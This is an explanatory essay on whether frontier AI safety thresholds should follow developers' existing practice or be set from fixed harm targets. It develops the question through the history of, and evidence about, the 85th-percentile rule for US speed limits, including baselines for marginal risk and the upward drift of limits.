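# Should AI safety thresholds follow what developers already do, or be set independently?

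## What a safety threshold is and where its number comes from

A safety threshold is the point at which a danger is considered too great and someone has to act on it. Speed limits are a familiar example, and traffic engineers have two very different ways of setting them.

On many American roads, engineers measure how fast people drive in free-flowing traffic, then post a limit near the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed. The 2023 edition of the US manual on traffic signs keeps this guidance but gives it less emphasis, according to Route Fifty's *Feds tout pedestrian, cyclist safety measures in new road design rules* (2023). The other way is to base the limit on the danger to pedestrians. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of twenty studies, estimates that a pedestrian hit by a car has a 5 percent chance of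 dying at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10 percent at 37 km/h, 50 percent at 59 km/h and 90 percent at 80 km/h.

Suppose 85 of every 100 drivers on a town street keep to 60 km/h or less. If the town based the speed limit on how people already drive, the limit would be 60, and a pedestrian hit at that speed has about a 50% chance of dying. If the town instead decided that a pedestrian who is hit should have a 95% chance of surviving, the limit for the same street would be 30. These risk figures are rougher than they look, because drivers often brake before they hit someone and the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias in the studies it pooled.

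A 2012 report for the US Federal Highway Administration described four methods for setting speed limits and found no consensus among practitioners about which to prefer. Companies that build the most powerful AI systems face a similar choice when they set safety thresholds, but with far less data on the harm.

### What a safety framework does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023, several of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report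 2026* (2026). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which have capability thresholds.

In a typical framework, the developer describes a path by which a model could lead to disaster, such as coaching an amateur through making a pathogen, and sets the ability that path depends on as a threshold. It then tests new models during training and before release. If a model has the ability, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the developer applies stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, and tighter protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model). Nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting a release if the safeguards are not ready.

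OpenAI went through these steps in public in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

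### Compute, capability and risk

The Critical level is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. There are two other kinds of threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares them in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anyone with the training records can check a model's total. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing, so the Forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter.

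A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period. The usual example, cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Of the three kinds of threshold, this one is closest to what people care about. It is also the hardest to apply to AI, because there is little accident history from which to estimate a probability.

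Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Of the three, compute is the easiest to measure but has the weakest link to harm. Capability falls between compute and risk on both counts, and the Forum says this is why developers use capability thresholds most.

An important drawback of capability thresholds is that many contain no number. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward a known threat, but no number defines "meaningful". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly calls for risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. By contrast, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, the verdict on a capability threshold reflects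 "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework does specify a size of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But a risk threshold also needs a probability above which such an incident becomes unacceptable, and the framework gives none.

A safety threshold can be defined with a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. But when a threshold depends on a word like "meaningful" or "significant", someone has to decide how much that is, and it is very tempting to go by what everyone else treats as acceptable.

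### Practice or harm

A practice-based threshold is set according to what the regulated parties, or their peers, already do. In the pure form of the method, the speed limit on the town street is the 85th percentile of measured speeds, and injuries are not part of the calculation.

A fixed harm target is a limit on harm that someone chooses without reference to current conduct, and the threshold is calculated from it. For example, if p(v) is the chance that a pedestrian dies when hit at speed v, the speed limit is the highest v for which p(v) is at or below the target. A target of 5 percent gives a limit of 30 km/h, and a target of 10 percent gives 37 km/h. Choosing between these targets is a value judgment that crash data cannot settle.

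The two kinds of limit can be told apart by what changes them. If every driver on the street sped up by 10 km/h, the limit copied from drivers' speeds would rise by 10 km/h, while the limit derived from pedestrian survival would stay the same. If carmakers fitted softer bumpers and pedestrians survived faster impacts, the survival limit would rise, but the copied limit would not change until drivers changed their speed.

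Some thresholds fall between following practice and being set independently. For example, a government might set last year's death rate as the maximum for all future years. That limit comes from practice but stays the same when practice changes. A threshold can keep following practice only if its reference point is updated, so whether the reference point is fixed or updated may matter as much as where it came from.

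A third way to set a number is to weigh benefits against harms. The LRRB, a road research board in Minnesota, lists optimization among the methods for setting speed limits. Engineers using it look for the limit with the lowest total cost to society, counting travel time as well as crashes. Anthropic does something loosely similar in its Risk Reports, which state whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This method doesn't need a target fixed in advance, but it does need estimates of harm, so it is limited by the same shortage of data as a risk threshold.

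### Three things "following practice" can mean

People who argue about whether AI thresholds should follow practice are often arguing about different things.

Existing practice can be evidence of what is feasible. The pedestrian meta-analysis recommends limits of 30 to 40 km/h where many people walk, partly because the countries with the lowest road death rates commonly use such limits. Their example shows that a 30 km/h limit is workable in a town, but it doesn't provide the 5 percent figure. Similarly, if one AI developer runs a strong misuse filter on a popular product, a rival will find it hard to argue that such filters are impractical. Few people object to using practice this way, and it tends to raise standards.

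The number can also come from existing practice, as with the 85th percentile speed. European transport regulators have a principle called GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a precedent for judging AI models by comparison. The rule is demanding if the state of the art is already safe, but if it is poor, the rule permits that poor level until someone improves on it.

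A developer with a stricter standard can also use its competitors' laxer practice as an excuse to relax it, as clauses in several safety frameworks allow. If the developer were really taking its threshold from practice, it would also tighten the threshold when competitors tightened theirs. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison is a little unfair, since one airline's crashes don't make another airline's precautions pointless. If attackers can already get what they want from a rival's AI model, safeguards on a developer's own model may protect fewer people. Whether the excuse holds up depends on how much risk the loosening adds and how much risk already exists.

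### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk that exists, whoever causes it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline.

Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack in a world without AI is 10 in 10,000 per year. Company A releases a model with weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 20 in 10,000. Company B then releases a similar model with equally weak safeguards. Most of the people who would misuse it already have A's model, so the absolute risk rises only to 21 in 10,000. B's marginal risk is 1 in 10,000 compared with a world that already has A's model, but 10 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI, because B's model alone would have raised the chance from 10 to 20.

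B can report either figure truthfully. If eight more companies follow and each adds another 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack reaches 29 in 10,000, almost three times its starting level. Yet every company after A can show that it added very little.

Marginal risk can still be a useful measure. Williams and colleagues call it sensible in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their total probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also favours it where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is stated in absolute terms. A relative figure, such as the 5 percent increase in risk from B's release, is not enough, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For some dangers, marginal risk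 cannot be calculated in the usual way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baseline risk from the historical frequency of events without language models, but notes that an AI system escaping human control has no such baseline.

Where a baseline does exist, developers and evaluators have several to choose from:

| Baseline | Example | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind measured added harm from weapons assistance against a world without generative AI | Hardly ever |
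| Technology of a fixed year | OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for biology; Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons | Never |
| Human performance | Evaluators compare a model with people on the same task | Slowly |
| The firm's own last model | Evaluators compare a new version with the one before it | With each release |
| A rival's model | In the same 2025 framework, Google DeepMind allowed for weaker security if similar public models had weaker security | Whenever a rival releases something |

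Google DeepMind appears twice because a developer can use one baseline to define a threshold and another to decide how well to protect a model. This makes it hard to classify whole companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) claims that most frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art, which can make growing danger look like acceptable progress. That claim is too broad for at least the biological thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both use a world before today's models as their baseline.

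The case for an up-to-date baseline is that blocking the release of a model whose weights anyone can download achieves little if the model only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing such releases with existing tools and proprietary models. The case against is that each model may look incrementally safe while the models together become unacceptably dangerous, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns and the example of companies A and B shows. These positions are less opposed than they look, because a comparison with today's models helps to determine whether stopping one release would do any good, but not whether the total risk is tolerable. A developer that reports only that comparison leaves the total risk unassessed.

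*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers also share no common baseline, so their reported marginal risks cannot simply be added up or compared. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether the baseline should include models that competitors are only expected to release. If it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

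### Who sets the number

Where a threshold's number comes from is a separate question from who sets it. A traffic agency that sets a speed limit at the 85th percentile of drivers' speeds is a public authority that bases its number on existing practice. A company could adopt a fixed harm target without a regulator's involvement, for example by announcing that it will release no model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of contributing to 50 deaths.

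*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats regulators as the most legitimate people to set thresholds. An obvious argument for this is that the people who would suffer the harm have no vote inside a company. For now, though, the law mostly lets companies set their own thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Neither provision specifies where developers should set these thresholds.

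Calls to set thresholds "independently" are therefore ambiguous. They can mean that someone other than the companies should set the thresholds, or that the thresholds shouldn't be based on what the companies already do. A regulator that surveyed the industry and wrote the typical safeguard into law would be independent only in the first sense. Anthropic recommends in its current policy that third parties decide whether developers' arguments for the safety of their systems are adequate. This recommendation addresses who should judge, but leaves open whether they would measure those arguments against a limit on harm or against what other developers had managed to show.

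## How observed driving sets a speed limit

In the United States, state legislatures set default speed limits for whole classes of road, such as residential streets and rural freeways. To set a different limit on a particular stretch, a road agency must first carry out an engineering study, which includes measuring the 85th percentile speed.

### The procedure

Engineers choose a spot on the road and record the speeds of passing vehicles. They count only free-flowing vehicles, meaning those not slowed by another vehicle or a traffic signal. The Federal Highway Administration's national manual on road signs, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), advises engineers to stay about half a mile from any signal. The engineers then rank the speeds from lowest to highest and find the 85th percentile.

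Here are invented figures for 100 cars on a suburban main road:

| Speed (mph) | Cars at or below this speed | Drivers over the limit if it were set here |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 97 |
| 35 | 23 | 77 |
| 38 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 69 | 31 |
| 42 | 85 | 15 |
| 45 | 96 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 |

The 85th percentile speed is 42 mph. Signs can only show multiples of 5, so the engineers have to round. The nearest multiple is 40, which 31 of the 100 drivers exceed. But a State of Maine leaflet, *Why the “85th percentile” Speed?*, favours rounding up. That gives a limit of 45, which only 4 drivers exceed.

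The engineers can then lower the figure if the road has a bad crash record or hazards that drivers may miss. Agencies that do this most often set the limit 5 mph below the 85th percentile speed, and at the extreme 10 mph below, according to the National Motorists Association's *Speed Limit Fact Sheet*. In Texas, TxDOT's *Speed Zone Design* allows a total reduction of up to 12 mph for reasons that include a crash rate above the state average. Taking 12 mph off the 85th percentile speed in the example gives a limit of 30 mph. So the same 100 cars could lead to any limit from 30 to 45 mph, depending on how the engineers round and adjust.

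Adjustments seem to be common in practice. A chart of urban streets in *Speed Limit Relationships and Practices*, a National Academies guide for engineers, shows that posted limits are closer to the average speed than to the 85th percentile. On the chart's trend lines, a street with a 35 mph limit has an average speed of about 34 mph and an 85th percentile speed of about 39 mph. The guide attributes this to agencies considering more than the 85th percentile when they choose a limit. The chart also can't rule out that drivers sped up after the signs went in.

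### Where the rule came from

Taylor and Hwang, in *Eighty-Five Percent Solution*, found that the rule grew out of the young traffic engineering profession's wish to move more vehicles, decades before the 1964 safety study to which engineers often trace it. Their history is also a chapter of *Research Synthesis for AB 2363 Zero Traffic Fatalities Task Force* (2019), a University of California review by Grembek, Chen and colleagues for the state's transportation agency.

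In 1937 Wilbur Smith, then at Harvard, argued in his dissertation that the safest speed was near the top of the 10 mph band in which most vehicles travelled. If more than 15 percent of drivers went faster than that band, he thought a higher speed would probably be safe too. That year, a committee of the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, called it "obvious that most drivers operate at safe speeds most of the time". It cited a rate of only one injury accident per quarter of a million miles driven. For roads with few or no past collisions, the committee suggested using the speed that 80 or 90 percent of vehicles did not exceed.

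In a 1938 pamphlet, Harold Hammond and Franklin Kreml presented the 85 percent figure as an assumption. They wrote that a practical way to find a reasonable maximum speed was "to assume that 85 per cent of the drivers are sufficiently careful". They added that it was "absolutely necessary" for engineers to check the result against accidents and adjust it. A 1945 manual likewise called the 85th percentile the safe speed only "if the accident record has been low".

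Other early advice pushed limits upward. In 1941 the National Safety Council's committee told engineers never to post a limit more than 7 mph below the 85th percentile speed unless the road had exceptional hidden hazards. If more than 15 percent of vehicles later exceeded the new limit by over 5 mph, engineers were to study the road again and consider raising the limit. This advice is one source of the worry that limits drift upward.

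Over the next two decades, writers on traffic engineering increasingly left out the accident check. In 1958 Norman Kennedy, a Berkeley professor, wrote that drivers above the 85th percentile "are usually considered to be driving faster than is safe". Taylor and Hwang conclude that engineers had turned the 85th percentile speed from a starting point into a best practice without any study showing that it was the safest speed.

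### The case for the rule

This rule has a serious defence despite its weak origin. Many of the people who drive on a road know where the bend tightens and which driveway is hidden, while an engineer may see it for only one afternoon. Drivers also have a strong incentive to avoid a crash. A speed survey pools their judgments about what speed is safe, which reflect details that no formula would capture.

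Defenders of the rule also argue that it makes the law easier to enforce. A limit of 30 mph on the example road would make 97 of 100 drivers offenders, and the police, unable to stop them all, would have to choose whom to stop. The National Academies' *Managing Speeds* warns that when most drivers routinely break speed limits, they may come to despise other traffic rules as well. It concludes that, in general, most drivers should obey a limit without being forced to, so that the police can concentrate on the worst offenders. With a limit of 45 mph and a tolerance of 5 mph, an officer on the example road would stop only drivers going faster than all 100 cars in the survey. J.E. Johnston, an early advocate of the rule, compared setting limits this way to making a suit fit the man in 1950.

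This defence holds only if most drivers judge risk well and if drivers ignore limits far below their usual speeds. Many defenders also claim that drivers close to the average speed crash least.

### Whether drivers judge the risk well

Drivers tend to underestimate their own speed, by about 10 percent at 70 mph and by up to 30 percent at 35 mph, according to Grembek and colleagues. A driver who is off by 30 percent at 35 mph feels as though they are going about 25. Because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed, the car would hit with about twice the energy the driver expects. The larger error occurs at the speed more typical of streets where people walk.

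This evidence weakens the case but doesn't refute it. Cars have speedometers, and a driver who can't name a speed may still have learned how fast to take a familiar bend. A 2018 survey by the American Automobile Association's research foundation is a bigger problem for the rule. About 40 percent of respondents admitted to driving at least 10 mph over the limit on residential streets, yet 90 percent disapproved of doing so, which means at least 30 percent had done something they disapproved of. An engineer measuring speeds on those streets would have assumed that these drivers considered their speeds reasonable.

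Drivers also get little feedback to learn from. At the committee's 1937 rate of one injury accident per 250,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one about every 25 years. At the same rate, a one-mile street used by 10,000 cars a day would have about 15 a year, because those cars would cover 3.65 million miles on it annually. Nearly every driver could still honestly report that their speed had never caused trouble. The committee's figure also doesn't show whether there would have been fewer accidents at a lower speed.

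### Solomon's curve

The claim that drivers near the average speed crash least comes mainly from a 1964 study of crashes on main rural highways by David Solomon, a safety researcher at the federal agency that preceded the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). For each speed band, Solomon compared the number of vehicles involved in crashes with the amount of driving done at that speed. He plotted crash involvement against the difference from the average speed and got a U-shaped curve, with low involvement near the average and higher involvement for vehicles going much slower or much faster.

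Solomon's U-shaped curve seemed to explain why 85 was the right percentile. Engineers read it as showing low risk up to about one standard deviation above the average speed, and in a typical spread of speeds about 85 percent of vehicles travel no faster than that. California's traffic control committee, CTCDC (2023), still used this reasoning in a draft of the state's manual. In 1970 a research team used Solomon's curve, along with a newer study that found a shallower U, to recommend the 85th percentile rule to FHWA for the whole country.

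Later researchers found several problems with the curve. The most basic is that investigators have to estimate how fast a car was going before it crashed, and errors in those estimates can produce a U by themselves. Suppose 9,000 cars travel near the average speed, 500 much slower and 500 much faster, and exactly 1 percent of each group crashes. That makes 90 crashes in the middle group and 5 in each of the others. If investigators misjudge the speeds of 10 of the 90 crashed cars and put five in the slow group and five in the fast group, the crash rate appears to be 2 percent at both extremes and 0.9 percent in the middle, although speed made no difference. In its 2012 guide to setting speed limits, FHWA accepted that such errors probably explain the U, at least in general.

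Turning cars are another problem, because a car slowing to turn left is well below the average speed and in a risky position, but its low speed is a side effect of the turn. Ezra Hauer found in 2009 that the U-shaped curve becomes much flatter when turning vehicles are excluded. Fildes and Lee objected in a 1993 review that researchers had mostly studied particular settings, such as rural highways, and then applied the results to every kind of road.

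Even a perfectly measured U-shaped curve would not justify setting limits by the 85th percentile. It would show that driving much faster or slower than the cars around you is dangerous, but not whether everyone would be safer if all the traffic slowed down. If all the cars on the example road did 30 mph, or all did 60, every driver would be exactly at the average, so the curve couldn't show which speed was safer.

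The 2012 guide does include a formula for how crashes change with the average speed of traffic. If the average speed on a road changes from V₁ to V₂, the number of fatal crashes is multiplied by (V₂/V₁)^3.6 and the number of injury crashes by (V₂/V₁)^2. If the average on the example road rose from 38 to 40 mph, the formula would predict about 20 percent more fatal crashes and 11 percent more injury crashes. The formula gives the 85th percentile speed no special role. A footnote in the guide describes the original evidence for the 85th percentile as "dated research" that "may not be valid under scrutiny".

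The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found no strong evidence that the 85th percentile speed has the lowest crash involvement (*Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles*, 2017, quoted in Jalopnik's *Where The '85th Percentile Rule' For Speed Limits Falls Short*). According to the National Academies, the Board then asked FHWA to remove the manual's advice to set limits within 5 mph of the 85th percentile and to require engineers to weigh factors that had been optional. It also wanted engineers to check their results with expert software and, on urban roads, to use an approach that starts from the impact a human body can survive.

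### Whether drivers ignore low limits

The evidence supports the claim about compliance better than the claims about safety. In 1949 a University of Illinois team found that traffic "consistently ignores posted speed limits". More recent research reviewed in the National Academies' guide shows that drivers do adjust their speed when the limit changes, but usually by only a fraction of the change in the limit. An agency that replaces a 45 mph sign with a 30 mph sign and does nothing else should expect most drivers to break the new limit.

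But this argument shows only that signs and policing may fail to enforce a low limit, not that the speed drivers prefer is safe. Agencies can also narrow the lanes, add speed cameras or time the traffic lights so that drivers gain nothing by speeding. *Managing Speeds* itself accepts that lower speeds are desirable on some roads, such as local streets, even though drivers comply poorly, and it suggests physical traffic calming there.

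### What the driver's choice leaves out

Even if every driver judged risk perfectly, basing the limit on their choices would still be a problem, because drivers have most reason to weigh the risk to themselves. A driver who speeds up on a busy street saves some time at slightly more risk to themselves, but puts pedestrians, who gain nothing, in much more danger. Economists call this kind of risk to others an externality, and *Managing Speeds* gives it as the best justification for having speed limits.

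Let c(v) be a driver's own loss from travelling at speed v, including time and personal risk, and let h(v) be the expected harm to other people, which rises with speed. A driver who considers only c picks the speed at which c′(v) = 0. The total loss to everyone is c(v) + h(v), and its slope at that speed is h′(v), which is greater than zero, so slowing down slightly would reduce the total. Most drivers also care about not killing anyone, but they will still choose to drive too fast as long as they give other people's safety less than its full weight.

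Surveying more drivers doesn't help, because a large sample can cancel out random mistakes, such as one person's overconfidence and another's nerves, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. Taylor and Hwang add that drivers' own risk may be becoming an even poorer guide to the risk on the street, because airbags and crumple zones protect the people inside a car more than the people it hits.

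How much this matters depends on the road. *Managing Speeds* suggests that the risk to others may be fairly small on a lightly used interstate highway and quite large beside a school. Sundquist notes in *85th percentile rule was supposed to be a starting point* that the rule's originators thought it worked best in rural settings. On an empty rural highway, the drivers choosing the speed are mostly the people who would be hurt in a crash. On the suburban road in the example, the 85th percentile speed of 42 mph is about 68 km/h, well above the 59 km/h at which a pedestrian who is hit has a 50 percent chance of dying.

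### The rule's standing today

FHWA now makes much the same distinction between kinds of road. In the December 2023 edition of its manual, it kept the advice to post a limit within 5 mph of the 85th percentile speed, but only for freeways, expressways and rural highways outside built-up areas. Even there, engineers should first consider all the other factors and follow the advice only if they find no reason for a different limit. In *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), the rule that adopted the new edition, FHWA explains that pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are generally absent from these roads.

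On urban and suburban main roads, and on rural highways that serve as a town's main street, the manual advises against using the 85th percentile without considering six factors:

- the surroundings, including land use, driveways, parking, and pedestrian and cycling activity
- the physical road, including lane width, curves and sight distance
- the type of area, such as a city district or a small town centre
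- reported crashes over at least 12 months
- the spread of free-flowing speeds, including the median and the 85th percentile
- trends in past speed studies

The list is guidance, but the manual requires every study to consider the road's context. FHWA added the median speed because limits below it tend to produce excessive violations, which would count against a limit of 35 on the example road. If the 85th percentile speed is well above the posted limit and the surroundings don't justify a higher one, engineers should consider redesigning the road or increasing enforcement instead of raising the limit.

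FHWA did only part of what the Board had asked. It narrowed the 5 mph advice instead of deleting it and left the use of expert software optional. It also denied that there had ever been a requirement to set limits at the 85th percentile speed. That is legally correct, but it understates how much weight engineers gave the old advice. The National Academies' guide still describes the 85th percentile approach as the typical one in the United States.

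Later documents have kept to the 2023 position. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding, FHWA-sponsored guide, advises engineers not to use the 85th percentile as the sole consideration on urban and suburban main roads. The Institute of Transportation Engineers, whose early members helped spread the rule, now goes further. Its guidance page, *Setting Speed Limits*, treats the 85th percentile as a description of how people drive, which cannot by itself show the appropriate speed for any road. Several states, including Ohio, are giving more weight to pedestrians and cyclists when they set limits, according to SSTI's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule* (2025).

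FHWA has said that it may eventually remove its advice on setting speed limits from the manual, but it has not yet done so. For the March 2026 revision, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists only two edits to the speed limit section: a fuller title for a handbook and a corrected spelling of "percentile".

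## Whether setting limits from driving pushes speeds upward

Critics of the 85th percentile rule say that it can keep raising limits without any change in the road. Engineers find that drivers exceed a limit and raise it to match. Drivers then go faster, and the next survey justifies another rise. IIHS's *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years* describes state maximum limits in much this way. Supporters of a higher limit often argue that it only brings the law into line with how people drive, but once the limit goes up, people drive faster again. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research group that American car insurers fund.)

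If drivers speed up even a little when a limit is raised, setting limits from how fast people drive pushes speeds upward somewhat. How far this cycle of rising speeds and limits goes depends on how strongly drivers respond.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose the 85th percentile speed on a road is

V = a + bL

L is the posted limit in mph, and a stands for everything else that affects speed, such as lane width. The response strength, b, is how many mph drivers speed up when the limit rises by 1 mph. It is 0 if drivers ignore the sign and 1 if they speed up by as much as the limit rises. After each survey, engineers reset L to V, rounded up to the next multiple of 5.

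Take two roads that both start with a limit of 35 mph:

| | Road A (a = 36, b = 0.2) | Road B (a = 25, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the limit is 35 | 43, so the limit becomes 45 | 42.5, so the limit becomes 45 |
| Speed when the limit is 45 | 45, so the limit stays at 45 | 47.5, so the limit becomes 50 |
| Speed when the limit is 50 | | 50, so the limit stays at 50 |

The first survey gives almost the same result on both roads, but by the time the limits settle, drivers have sped up by 2 mph on road A and 7.5 mph on road B.

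If b is below 1, the limit without rounding moves toward a/(1 − b), the only value at which it equals the 85th percentile speed. Each reset leaves a fraction b of the remaining distance, so the steps get smaller. Rounding up adds less than 5 mph to the final limit. If b is 1 or more, the speed is always above the limit, so the limit keeps rising.

In the model, if the 85th percentile speed starts g mph above the limit, the limit eventually rises by g/(1 − b) mph, and speeds rise by b times that amount. With a starting gap of 8 mph, speeds rise by 2 mph if b is 0.2, 8 mph if b is 0.5 and 32 mph if b is 0.8.

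Engineers often post a limit below the 85th percentile speed, which weakens the loop. If they subtracted 5 mph after every survey, road B would settle at 40 mph instead of 50. If engineers applied the rule strictly, it would also lower a limit that starts above a/(1 − b).

The dispute about drift is therefore largely about b, and the same would be true for AI developers if thresholds followed their own conduct. Grembek and colleagues, who warned California about upward drift in 2019, illustrate the drift with an example from Ezra Hauer in which about half of drivers exceed the limit whatever it is. In that example, the median speed rises by 1 mph for every 1 mph added to the limit, so b is 1 and the drift never stops. The example shows how drift could happen, but it assumes that drivers respond very strongly to changes in the limit.

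### What happened when agencies changed the signs

Defenders of the rule cite the Federal Highway Administration's *Effects of Raising and Lowering Speed Limits on Selected Roadway Sections* (1997). Its researchers measured speeds at 98 sites in 22 states before and after local agencies changed the limit. The agencies lowered it by 5 to 20 mph at 57 sites and raised it by 5 to 15 mph at the other 41. Roadside equipment recorded free-flowing vehicles for 24 hours at a time, and the researchers usually took the same measurements on a similar nearby road with an unchanged limit. They recorded about 1.6 million vehicles in total.

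Drivers hardly reacted to the new limits, with average changes in speed below 1.5 mph whether the limit went up or down. At the 15 sites where agencies raised the limit by 10 or 15 mph, the 85th percentile speed rose from 43.3 to 43.8 mph, while on the comparison roads it fell by 0.7 mph. The limit rose by an average of 11 mph at these sites, so b was about 0.05, or about 0.11 after adjusting for the fall on the comparison roads. At the 26 sites where the limit rose by 5 mph, the 85th percentile speed fell by 0.2 mph, the same as on the comparison roads.

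The researchers also looked separately at 21 sites where agencies had raised the limit to within 5 mph of the 85th percentile speed. Raising the limit this way is the first step of the supposed loop. Speeds at these sites changed by less than 1 mph.

The share of drivers over the limit did fall. At the 15 sites where the limit was raised most, it dropped from 85 percent to 34 percent, mostly because the limit was higher. A second survey on those roads would have given engineers much less reason to raise the limit again.

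The study's main weakness is that the agencies chose which limits to change. The researchers had wanted to assign changes at random, but only three states showed even limited interest. Others objected that the law required an engineering study first, or that they might be sued. Where agencies raised limits, about 80 percent of drivers had typically been exceeding the old one. Drivers who already ignore a limit have little reason to react when it changes, so b may be higher on other roads.

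This bias matters less for the question of drift, because the rule calls for a higher limit on the roads where most drivers ignore the existing one. But the second time the rule was applied, the existing limit would be much closer to drivers' own speeds, and they might pay more attention to it. Individual roads also varied around the average. On one Virginia road where the limit went from 35 to 45 mph, the average speed rose by 3.1 mph, while on a Texas road where it went from 40 to 55 mph, the average speed fell by 1.5 mph.

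The results also do not apply to freeways. The Federal Highway Administration had data from only four interstate sections, which it put in an appendix. It warned readers not to use the findings in debates about roads that had been under the old national maximum limit.

### Studies that found a stronger response

Other before-and-after studies suggest a higher b. Grembek and colleagues found that 20 to 40 percent of a change in the limit typically carries over to the average speed, on both freeways and ordinary roads, so a 5 mph cut would slow traffic by 1 to 2 mph. With stronger enforcement, the drop may be closer to 3 mph, which gives a b of 0.6. They also cite evidence that the fastest drivers slow down much more than the average driver, so b could be higher for the 85th percentile speed than for the average.

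The choice of measure matters in Boston, which cut its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in January 2017. Hu and Cicchino's *Lowering the speed limit from 30 mph to 25 mph in Boston* compared speeds there with speeds in Providence, Rhode Island, where the limit stayed the same. The average speed in Boston fell by only 0.3 percent, less than 0.1 mph for a car doing 30, and the drop was not statistically significant. Measured by average speed, b was about 0.02, lower than in most of the federal results.

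The fastest drivers did slow down. The odds that a vehicle was going faster than 35 mph fell by 29.3 percent. On a street where 15 of every 100 drivers had been exceeding 35, that drop would leave about 11. If speeds there followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mph, the 85th percentile speed would fall by about 1 mph, giving a b of about 0.2. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a change in the law can barely affect the average speed while noticeably lowering the speed that engineers use to set limits.

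Boston's change also covered the whole city, and officials publicised it through advertisements and the press, according to IIHS's *City drivers slow down for lower speed limit in Boston*. The agencies in the federal study gave their changes routine publicity.

British cities have had mixed results with 20 mph limits. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* compared speeds on 66 streets before the new limit and a year after it. The average speed fell by 1.34 mph, with larger falls on faster roads. If the old limit was 30 mph, as it usually is on British urban streets, b was about 0.13. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* found little effect on speeds or casualties in Belfast one and three years after the city put up 20 mph signs in its centre. The same paper also cites a pilot scheme in Portsmouth where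 speeds fell by 0.9 to 1.9 mph.

Most of this evidence comes from lowered speed limits, but upward drift in speeds depends on how drivers respond to raised ones. Drivers may respond differently to the two. A driver who has been holding back can speed up as soon as the limit rises, while one used to driving at 40 mph may find it hard to slow to 30.

### What short studies on short roads can miss

The federal researchers took nearly all of their measurements within two years of a change in the speed limit. They returned to a few roads several times to look for slower effects, but only three of those with higher limits had a measurement after about two years. Compared with before the change, the 85th percentile speed was 2 mph higher on one road, the same on another and 1 mph lower on the third. Three roads are too few to show whether drivers get used to a higher limit over a decade.

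They also excluded any road where the limit changed more than once during the study, because they could not have separated the effects of each change. That was sensible for measuring b, but it removed the roads where repeated rises might have been visible.

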